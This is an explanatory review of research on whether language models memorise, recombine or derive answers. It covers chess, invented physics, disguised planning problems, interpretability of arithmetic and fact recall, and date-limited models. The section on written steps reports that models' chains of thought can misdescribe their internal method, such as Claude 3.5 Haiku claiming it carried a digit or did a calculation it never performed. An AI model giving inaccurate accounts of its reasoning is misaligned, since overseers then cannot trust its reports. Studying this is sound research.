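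The illegal moves are the more convincing evidence, as the researchers say. Random positions may be harder to play well, but the rules for moving a knight are the same everywhere. A model that had learned the rules as a general procedure should still follow them when the pieces are in odd places. Other explanations account for part of the effect, however. The line of text that describes a random position is unusual, and the researchers did not try other ways of presenting the board. They also limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens. Claude began 200 of its 500 replies on random positions by reasoning at length, against the instructions, and reached the limit. In the other 300 replies, 54.3% of the moves were illegal, so the limit explains some of the failures but not most.

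Pleiss and colleagues also conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because GPT-5's loss was about 16 times as high on random positions as on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning. This argument is much less convincing. The ratio grew because the loss on familiar positions fell almost to nothing. In absolute terms, reasoning helped most on random positions, where it reduced the loss by about 550 points per move. A large ratio is also not evidence of memorised games, since Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained by playing against itself without human games, had an average loss about 14 times as high on one kind of position as on another.

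The researchers found that progress on random positions was slowing between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they had tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Letting it reason more cut its loss on these positions by 65%. Models that must answer immediately depend heavily on familiar positions. With more reasoning, GPT-5 made up much of the difference, though its average loss per move was still about the value of a knight or bishop.

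### Invented laws of physics

A random chess position is new, but the rules of chess are in every model's training text. Zhang changed the rules too, by inventing three worlds with different physical laws. He described in everyday language what an observer would see in each world and asked models to work out the laws. In the first world, a force produces a speed instead of an acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. For example, a block moves at full speed from the instant a steady pull begins. The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. In the third, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, including the swing of a spring, the temperature of a cup, the spin of a top and the size of an orbit.

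The models worked in four stages: they proposed rules that explained the observations, rewrote the rules so that somebody else could apply them, predicted what would happen in new situations, and checked their own work for errors. Each stage took place in a new session, in which the model had access only to the text it had produced earlier. The instructions banned technical terms such as "acceleration" and "friction", even to say that they didn't apply. Two language models judged the results, and a person reviewed their disagreements if there were too many.

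Zhang ran five trials per model in each world. To pass, a model had to get the rules, the rewriting and every prediction right. In the first two worlds, its list of rules also had to be well organised.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force gives speed | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Everything decays | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

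The first row understates what the models could do. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials. It failed three only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Without the requirement that rules be concise and well organised, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. These successes are hard to explain as retrieval, since the prompt never mentions the law and ordinary textbooks teach a different one. But Gemini came up with F = ma after reading the same observations in four of its five trials.

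Aristotle's mechanics was difficult for a different reason: the models had certainly read about it, but nearly always in texts explaining that it was wrong. In one trial, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a sealed chamber with no air, whereas Aristotle held that a vacuum was impossible. Some failures were less serious, such as when Claude called a body "denser". The judges objected because the concept of density was not allowed, even though the word is a natural way to describe what one sees.

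In the world of decay, 37 of 60 numerical predictions were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. The models often applied the decay to energy and calculated everything else from it. This gives the wrong answer for a spring, whose swing should shrink from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell to 0.37 of its starting value, the swing would fall only to the square root of that, about 0.61, which gives 6.1 cm.

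The scores of zero make the models look worse than these predictions do. If each numerical prediction has a 62% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, a model gets all four right only about 15% of the time, or in about two trials in 15, before it has to pass the other stages. The models did have trouble finding the law, though. Half of the failures at the first stage came from not realising that one rate applied to all four kinds of object. The models also often missed their own errors. In each of the three worlds, at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an error ended with the model reporting none.

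The models' errors are more informative than their ranking, which means little with only five trials per model. The models applied known relations between energy and motion in cases where those relations did not hold. Such relations are procedural knowledge that a model learns from physics textbooks. If the models had purely derived their answers, they would not have used these relations, though they could not have found the new laws by retrieval alone.

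### How-to text as a source of plans

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and the web is full of plans, such as recipes, repair guides and official procedures. In early work, researchers asked language models to break household jobs, such as making breakfast, into steps. The steps usually sounded sensible, but a robot could not always carry them out. SayCan, a system reviewed in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), therefore combined the model's suggestions with estimates of which actions would succeed.

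*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much of this material there is. It extracted 351,162 procedures of 5 to 15 steps, on 14 topics, from 980,000 web pages of tutorials and guides, and set aside 7,000 as a test. A model receives the goal, a list of resources and the number of steps, and has to write the procedure. Another model then checks it for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. In a procedure for selling a share in a jointly owned flat, one model included the notary, the letter and the receipt, but left out the 30 days that the seller must wait for the other owners to respond.

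RL on the remaining procedures raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points each. To test how much memorisation could inflate the scores, Chang and colleagues deliberately contaminated the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its score rose by only 3 points. So training on the right page does not guarantee a correct procedure, and a model that writes a good one has probably drawn on many similar texts. However, the judge that scored the answers agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time, and it compared each answer with the original procedure instead of carrying out the answer's steps.

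### Stacking blocks under other names

Planning researchers prefer problems in which a program can check every step. PlanBench, a collection that Kambhampati's group introduced in 2022, includes 600 problems from Blocksworld, each with three to five blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes the four actions allowed in Blocksworld: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

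Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It is tempting to deal with "A on B" first, by moving C out of the way and stacking A on B. But then B is under A, and nobody can put B on C without taking the tower apart again. The correct plan builds from the bottom:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
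6. Stack A on B.

Now replace the names with invented words. "Lurb X Y" stands for X being on Y, "tov X" for X being on the table, "mip X" for X having nothing on top, "quen X" for the hand holding X, and "zorp" for the hand being empty. The model is not told any of this. It learns only that lurb C A, tov A, tov B, mip B, mip C and zorp are true, that the goal is lurb A B and lurb B C, and that there are four actions:

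| Action | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dax X | mip X, tov X, zorp | quen X | mip X, tov X, zorp |
| Wug X | quen X | mip X, tov X, zorp | quen X |
| Fep X Y | quen X, mip Y | lurb X Y, mip X, zorp | quen X, mip Y |
| Blick X Y | lurb X Y, mip X, zorp | quen X, mip Y | lurb X Y, mip X, zorp |

Dax A is impossible at the start because mip A is not true. Blick C A is possible, and it makes mip A true. Continuing in this way gives the plan blick C A, wug C, dax B, fep B C, dax A, fep A B. This is the same plan as before, but a person would find this version much more tedious, and someone who understands blocks well could still lose track of which mips are true. So not every drop in performance on renamed problems should be treated as proof of retrieval.

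PlanBench's own renamed version of Blocksworld is called Mystery Blocksworld. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested many models on both versions without first giving them a worked example.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |

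Models before o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved almost none of the disguised problems. Difficult notation does not fully explain these failures. When Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 what each disguised word meant, it still solved only 10% of the problems. A model that could both translate the words and plan should have done about as well as it did on the ordinary version.

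The gap was smaller for o1-preview but still large. It solved 37% of the problems when the researchers used completely random strings as names, so that it could not have seen that particular version before. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results for Logistics, a set of delivery problems. There, o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with new ones. It also did poorly on longer problems, solving just 24% of 110 larger Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names.

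### Has the gap closed?

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated problems from eight kinds of planning task, and a program checked every plan. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Disguised versions of the problems replaced all the names of actions, facts and objects with random strings. The best model tested on both versions did almost as well on the disguised problems as on the originals.

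| Model | Ordinary names, out of 360 | Random names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer problems when random names replaced the ordinary ones, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 41% fewer for DeepSeek-R1. On Blocksworld alone, it solved 34 of 45 problems with ordinary names and 31 with random ones. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with random names, solving 39 problems compared with 35.

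Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on the disguised problems does not seem to have depended on recognising the underlying tasks. Its chain of thought shows that it often did recognise a task from its structure. For instance, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, when every word in the description was new, and could then have used whatever it had learned about Sokoban from its training text. Corrêa and colleagues saw this in four of the eight kinds of task, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. But Gemini solved 7 fewer problems when they were disguised in the four tasks it recognised, out of 104, and also 7 fewer in the four it did not, out of 141.

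Gemini still wrote considerably longer chains of thought for the disguised problems than for those with familiar names, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The remaining gap may therefore be partly due to the model running out of tokens.

Other recent results are less clear. La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models on Mystery Blocksworld, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4's low score does not show how much the names mattered, because they tested ordinary Blocksworld separately, on problems of varying complexity. GPT-5.4 also solved only 21% of a set of warehouse problems and 49% of the Logistics problems. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across the four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4, so the settings may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores. A language model also graded the plans by comparing each one with a reference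 answer, a method that can make mistakes when a problem has several correct plans.

The cleanest measurement of the effect of names comes from an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The problems were otherwise identical, so the change of names must have caused the drop. The extra errors were badly formed actions and actions that were impossible at that point. With only 40 problems, small differences don't mean much, but a fall of 27.5 points is probably real.

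These results do not support Kambhampati's original claim that models have planning knowledge but cannot assemble it, though it was a fair description of GPT-4. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves about as many disguised problems as the best planning programs. Stored plans cannot explain this, because the problems are new and the names are random. The models that still lose a quarter or more of their successes when problems are disguised seem to depend on familiar words to choose the right method, as an imperfect recombiner would.

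Recombination and derivation are harder to tell apart here. The problem description states every rule, so a model does not need to have read about the particular task. But it still needs a way to search for a plan, and training text contains many accounts of how to search. A model that still solves the problem after the names are changed can apply a method without its usual vocabulary, but this does not show where the model got the method.

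### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee and colleagues, at Apple, kept the rules of four puzzles fixed and made the problems larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The other two puzzles were River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom, and a version of Blocksworld.

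The researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and compared two of them with versions that do not reason at length. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Close to that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help.

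That last result is the most damaging, because a model given the method only has to follow the steps, without recalling or inventing them. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

Critics replied that the tests measured something else. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers included such cases and scored them as failures, even when a model correctly said the puzzle was impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the same problem. The objection is right, but it applies to only one of the four puzzles.

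The *Comment* also discusses how small errors add up in long answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it writes T tokens without a mistake with probability pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, a model that is right 99.99% of the time succeeds about 37% of the time, and one that is right 99.9% of the time almost never does. Accuracy can therefore collapse on long answers even when the model knows the method. The models were also limited to 64,000 tokens, and writing out the 16,383 moves for 14 disks would take about 82,000, even at five tokens per move.

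These points explain failures on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain why the models began to write less while they still had space, or why the algorithm did not help. The collapse was a real weakness of those models, but it is weak evidence for retrieval, because a person who knows the Tower of Hanoi method would also make mistakes, or give up, long before move 1,023.

Bubeck replied that the weakness came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 on do not have it. He gave Quanta Magazine no puzzle scores, and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Kambhampati told the magazine that the Apple researchers had exposed the limit on how far a model's training lets it follow steps, which he calls its "inference horizon". He accepts that newer models can follow steps further, but thinks that most of the time they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

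The planning results support Bubeck's claim about the models' ability, if not his explanation of it. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, frontier models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for a lift-operating task. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed a well-known strategy that works for any number of blocks, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. The model could easily have read about this strategy, and its written steps may not describe what it did. But a general procedure explains long, correct plans for new problems much better than a larger collection of stored examples.

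## What happens inside the model, and what its written steps show

Models can get the same score in different ways. To answer 226 − 68, one model may recall a stored answer, 158. Another may apply a set of partial rules that narrow the answer down, and a third may carry out a procedure that works for any two numbers. All three would get full marks on common arithmetic problems. Altered problems help to tell them apart, but a drop in accuracy can have several causes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for the method in the model's weights and activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. To test their explanation, they change some activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

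### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained a one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network first memorised the training pairs. After 1,400 passes, it could answer those pairs but few others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Its accuracy on the training pairs was the same before and after the jump, even though its method had changed completely.

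The final method turns numbers into angles. A clock face with 12 positions shows how it works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using two identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 9 + 5, the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with these values is 60°, or 2 on the clock, which is the remainder when 14 is divided by 12. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score:

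cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The score for 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or about 1, the highest possible. The score for 3 is 0.87, and the score for 8 is −1.

If the network used only one circle of 113 positions, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is almost the same. The network uses five circles, on which adding 1 means moving 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions respectively. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 in total, while an answer one too high gets about −2.

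Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the sines and cosines of all five from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

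No training example mentioned trigonometry, so training can produce a general procedure that the data never states. The training algorithm found this method over thousands of passes, and the finished network can only apply it, unlike a model that derives a method while answering a question. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or a similar constraint, the network kept its memorised answers and never generalised.

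Later work suggests that the method starts to form well before it shows in the scores. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that scored only 0.40% because many of their training answers were wrong. Their weights already contained a rough version of the wave pattern, and a cleaned-up copy of that pattern scored 95.8%. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete within each neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one dominates. These findings don't mean that training will find a general method for every task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that even for modular addition, the fact that waves can solve the problem does not explain why training arrives at them.

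### A bag of partial rules

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic less elegantly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps.

To find the parts of a model that mattered, the researchers ran it on one sum and replaced a single component's output with the output that component gave for another sum, such as 21 + 17. They measured how far this shifted the model from the first answer towards the second. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers (1.5%) were enough to do the calculation.

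Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. In a made-up example, one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 160. Only 158 satisfies all three. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule.

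They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the sums that fitted that type's rule fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and fell less on other sums. In a second test, they used each sum's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons it would depend on. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

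Checkpoints published from throughout Pythia-6.9B's training show that the rules accumulated gradually and that no general algorithm ever replaced them, unlike in the modular addition network.

These findings help explain how the Command R models did the arithmetic within a slope calculation, which influence scores did not show. If those models work like Llama3-8B, they solve 17 − 5 by combining memorised rules, each of which covers many sums, rather than by looking up the answer or calculating it as a schoolchild would. This is still recombination, but the pieces are smaller and less reliable than a textbook method.

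The result may not apply to every model. Llama3-8B treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, while the method taught in schools works on separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues say a model that splits numbers into digits might learn something different. They also chose the types of rule by looking for patterns people can recognise, so they could have missed others.

### From Dallas to Austin

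*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital.

Single neurons in this model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers, built from 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret, such as one for Texas. They traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. Because the replacement only approximates the original model, they tested the explanation by changing the original model's activations.

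| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" hardly changes; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The researchers inserted the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland but left the word "Dallas" in place. A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin should still have answered "Austin".

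Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas, so a single answer can involve both retrieval and recombination. The two-step route combines stored facts, as in Prystawski and colleagues' example of the climate of France's capital, but here the model didn't write out the intermediate step.

The same model can also prepare for words it has not yet written. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". They found signs of such planning in about half the poems they examined. Choosing a rhyme in advance involves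 more than picking each word as it comes, but it is much easier than planning a long sequence of actions.

### Tracing components to their training text

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied influence functions to individual parts of a network, estimating how each piece of training text affected particular attention heads. It focused on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

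The researchers used Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored all the training text from the period in which these heads form. When they repeated that part of training without the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner, while removing or duplicating random samples had little effect. Many of the most influential samples were repetitive text with almost no meaning, such as XML files, database records and the string "AczgAczgAczg".

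The changes affected how quickly the heads formed, but models trained with and without the influential samples eventually had heads of similar strength. The heads kept developing even when the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the samples in the period, so no small set of documents is indispensable.

The kind of text matters more. The researchers had a language model identify the repetitive structures in the influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this artificial text made the heads 10 to 16% stronger by the end of the period in all four sizes of model. Like the symbol sequences that Jiang and colleagues used, it contained hardly any facts.

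However, an induction head is much simpler than a mechanism that gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. For larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues inspected only the top-ranked samples and did not retrain the models, because that would have taken too much compute.

### How complete the explanations are

Of the examples above, only modular addition has a nearly complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published successful cases, which show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why information moved from one word to another.

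Long answers are a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that interpreting the results takes a few hours of human work even for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a chain of thought can contain thousands. Nobody has a complete account of how a frontier model proves a theorem. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, find that theory lags far behind practice.

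### Written steps as evidence

The chain of thought is the main record of how a model solves a long problem, but it is not reliable. In Anthropic's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one internal path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, while training gave it a different method for doing the sum. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one inside it.

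Several experiments test whether a model's written steps affect its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps on a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did just as well. When the group trained the model only on correct steps, it sometimes wrote invalid ones and still reached the right solution, so a correct answer on this task did not require valid steps.

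In a 2024 study from New York University, strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute before it answers. William Merrill, one of the researchers, told a magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". The result shows what can happen on particular tasks, but not how often it happens when a large model solves ordinary problems.

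In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual steps in a chain of thought affect a model's confidence in its answers to ordinary mathematics problems. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured the change in its confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes in confidence. For example, if changing a step reduces the model's confidence from 95% to 91% in the first test and from 40% to 20% in the second, the step's score is (0.04 + 0.20)/2 = 0.12.

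The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, an average effect of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work.

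The researchers also deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions and asked the model to answer again. It kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. A chain of thought therefore mixes steps that the model uses with steps that it mostly ignores, and a reader cannot easily tell them apart.

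The difference is partly visible in the activations. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added the average difference to the activations of individual steps. In one Qwen model, doing this to a step whose error had not affected the answer changed a correct answer to a wrong one in up to 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The technique could also make a model's answer depend on a correct check it had written but not used, which fixed up to about 51% of the resulting errors.

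A step with a low score may still have been useful when the model wrote it. If a problem is easy, the model may be able to redo the calculation internally, so changing the written number does little harm. The researchers describe their method as approximate.

These findings weaken one argument that models derive answers from first principles, which is that their written steps look like somebody working out an answer. Bubeck made this argument when he discussed the unit distance proof. But if a model can reach the same answer after irrelevant steps, readable steps are poor evidence of how it found the answer.

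The findings also do not show that the model retrieved the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing anything, so a model can combine facts internally while writing something else or nothing at all. Kambhampati's idea that written steps help the model retrieve stored information could explain why irrelevant words do no harm, but it is less convincing for dots, which are the same for every problem. The extra computation that dots allow is at least as good an explanation for them.

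### Why hard problems may still need written work

The best defense of written reasoning is that a hard problem can require more consecutive steps than a model can do internally. Llama3-8B has 32 layers. If a solution takes 500 calculations and each depends on the one before, a single pass through those layers is unlikely to be enough, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Dots cannot replace those written results, because the next token is a dot whatever the model has just worked out. They let the model do more calculations in parallel, but they cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

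This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that deleting the highest-scoring steps hurt performance, and Nadgir and colleagues' finding that writing out intermediate equations helped. So the experiments with irrelevant steps and dots may be weak evidence about long proofs, where later steps depend on earlier results. Even there, the text might not accurately describe the model's method. A model could use the equations it has written but not the sentences that explain why it chose them.

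Outsiders can't yet check this for the most capable models. OpenAI has not published raw chains of thought from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have the same policy. The unit distance proof is public, but only OpenAI could change a step in the original chain of thought and see whether the model still finds the proof.

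## Tests of discovery: date-limited models and new proofs

Outsiders cannot inspect how a frontier model reasons, but they can test it on problems whose answers appear in none of its training documents. A correct answer then cannot be simple retrieval, although it remains unclear how large the pieces were that the model combined. Researchers can set such a test by training a model only on text written before a known discovery and checking whether it can make that discovery. This lets them control the training text, but so far they have built only small models this way. They can also test the strongest models on unsolved problems, although outsiders cannot see what those models were trained on.

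### General relativity from the library of 1911

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test with old text. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on a feature in *Nature*, describes his proposal. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test for artificial general intelligence.

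In the "Einstein test", a committee picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the system's developers in advance which one, and collects everything published before it. The system trains on that collection alone. It then gets a description of the puzzle that scientists faced at the time. It may also ask for experimental results, which the organisers supply if people of the period could have obtained them. To pass, it must produce a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. Wording the puzzle is difficult, because organisers who know the answer can easily stress the one fact that turned out to matter.

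Telling a modern model to act as if it were 1911 would be much cheaper than training a date-limited model. However, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only causally related to the question. A model playing an investor in 1928 might advise selling because of the 1929 crash without ever mentioning it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead present known discoveries to modern models as puzzles without the technical terms. But a model may still recognise the discovery, as Gemini recognised Sokoban when every word in the description was new.

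The choice of date also decides what the test measures. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, dates Einstein's key idea to 1907. He realised that someone in a closed box cannot tell whether the box is resting on a planet or accelerating through empty space, since dropped objects behave the same way in both cases. Einstein published this idea, the equivalence principle, four years before Hassabis's cutoff, so a model with a complete library from 1911 could read it there. The model would still have to find the right mathematics, which is the geometry of curved space, and then the equations that relate curvature to matter, which took Einstein until November 1915. A model limited to 1905 would have to find the principle as well.

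### What the models built so far can do

*talkie*, one of the largest date-limited models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text comes from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine and colleagues chose the date because American copyright on works from 1930 has expired. The model can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already 15 years old by the cutoff.

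They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from today's web. The twin did better on average, though the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and tasks with numbers. When the researchers removed questions about things nobody could have known in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half.

Their most interesting test used Python, a programming language from 1991. Each model was given a few Python functions as examples and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard set of short programming problems. The date-limited models did far worse than the modern ones. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example.

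In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, so that "hat" becomes "mfy". The model had to write the decoder, and did so correctly by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that the model understands inverse functions.

This is close to the experiment that was missing from Wu and colleagues' work on stored procedures, since the prompt supplies a method that the training text is known to lack. No Python programs existed in 1930, so the model cannot have retrieved one. But arithmetic books of the period explain that subtraction undoes addition, so the model had that idea from its training and the Python from its prompt. It could well have succeeded by luck, since a model that copies an example with small random changes will sometimes produce the right program in 100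 attempts. The result would be more convincing if the model could regularly invert different kinds of functions in few attempts. Larger date-limited models do better on the test, but the improvement is slow.

GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, is a more direct attempt at discovery. It came out of Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who wanted a model trained on no text from after 1900 to arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists the training stages in order: general text, five passes through old physics texts, fine-tuning, and RL aimed at discovery.

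张 reports that Hla gave the model physical observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light of the same colour releases more electrons but does not make them faster, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light arrives in packets, each with energy hf, where f is the frequency and h is a constant. An electron that needs energy W to escape leaves with at most hf − W. If each packet carries 3 units of energy and escape takes 2, the electron has at most 1 unit left, however many packets arrive.

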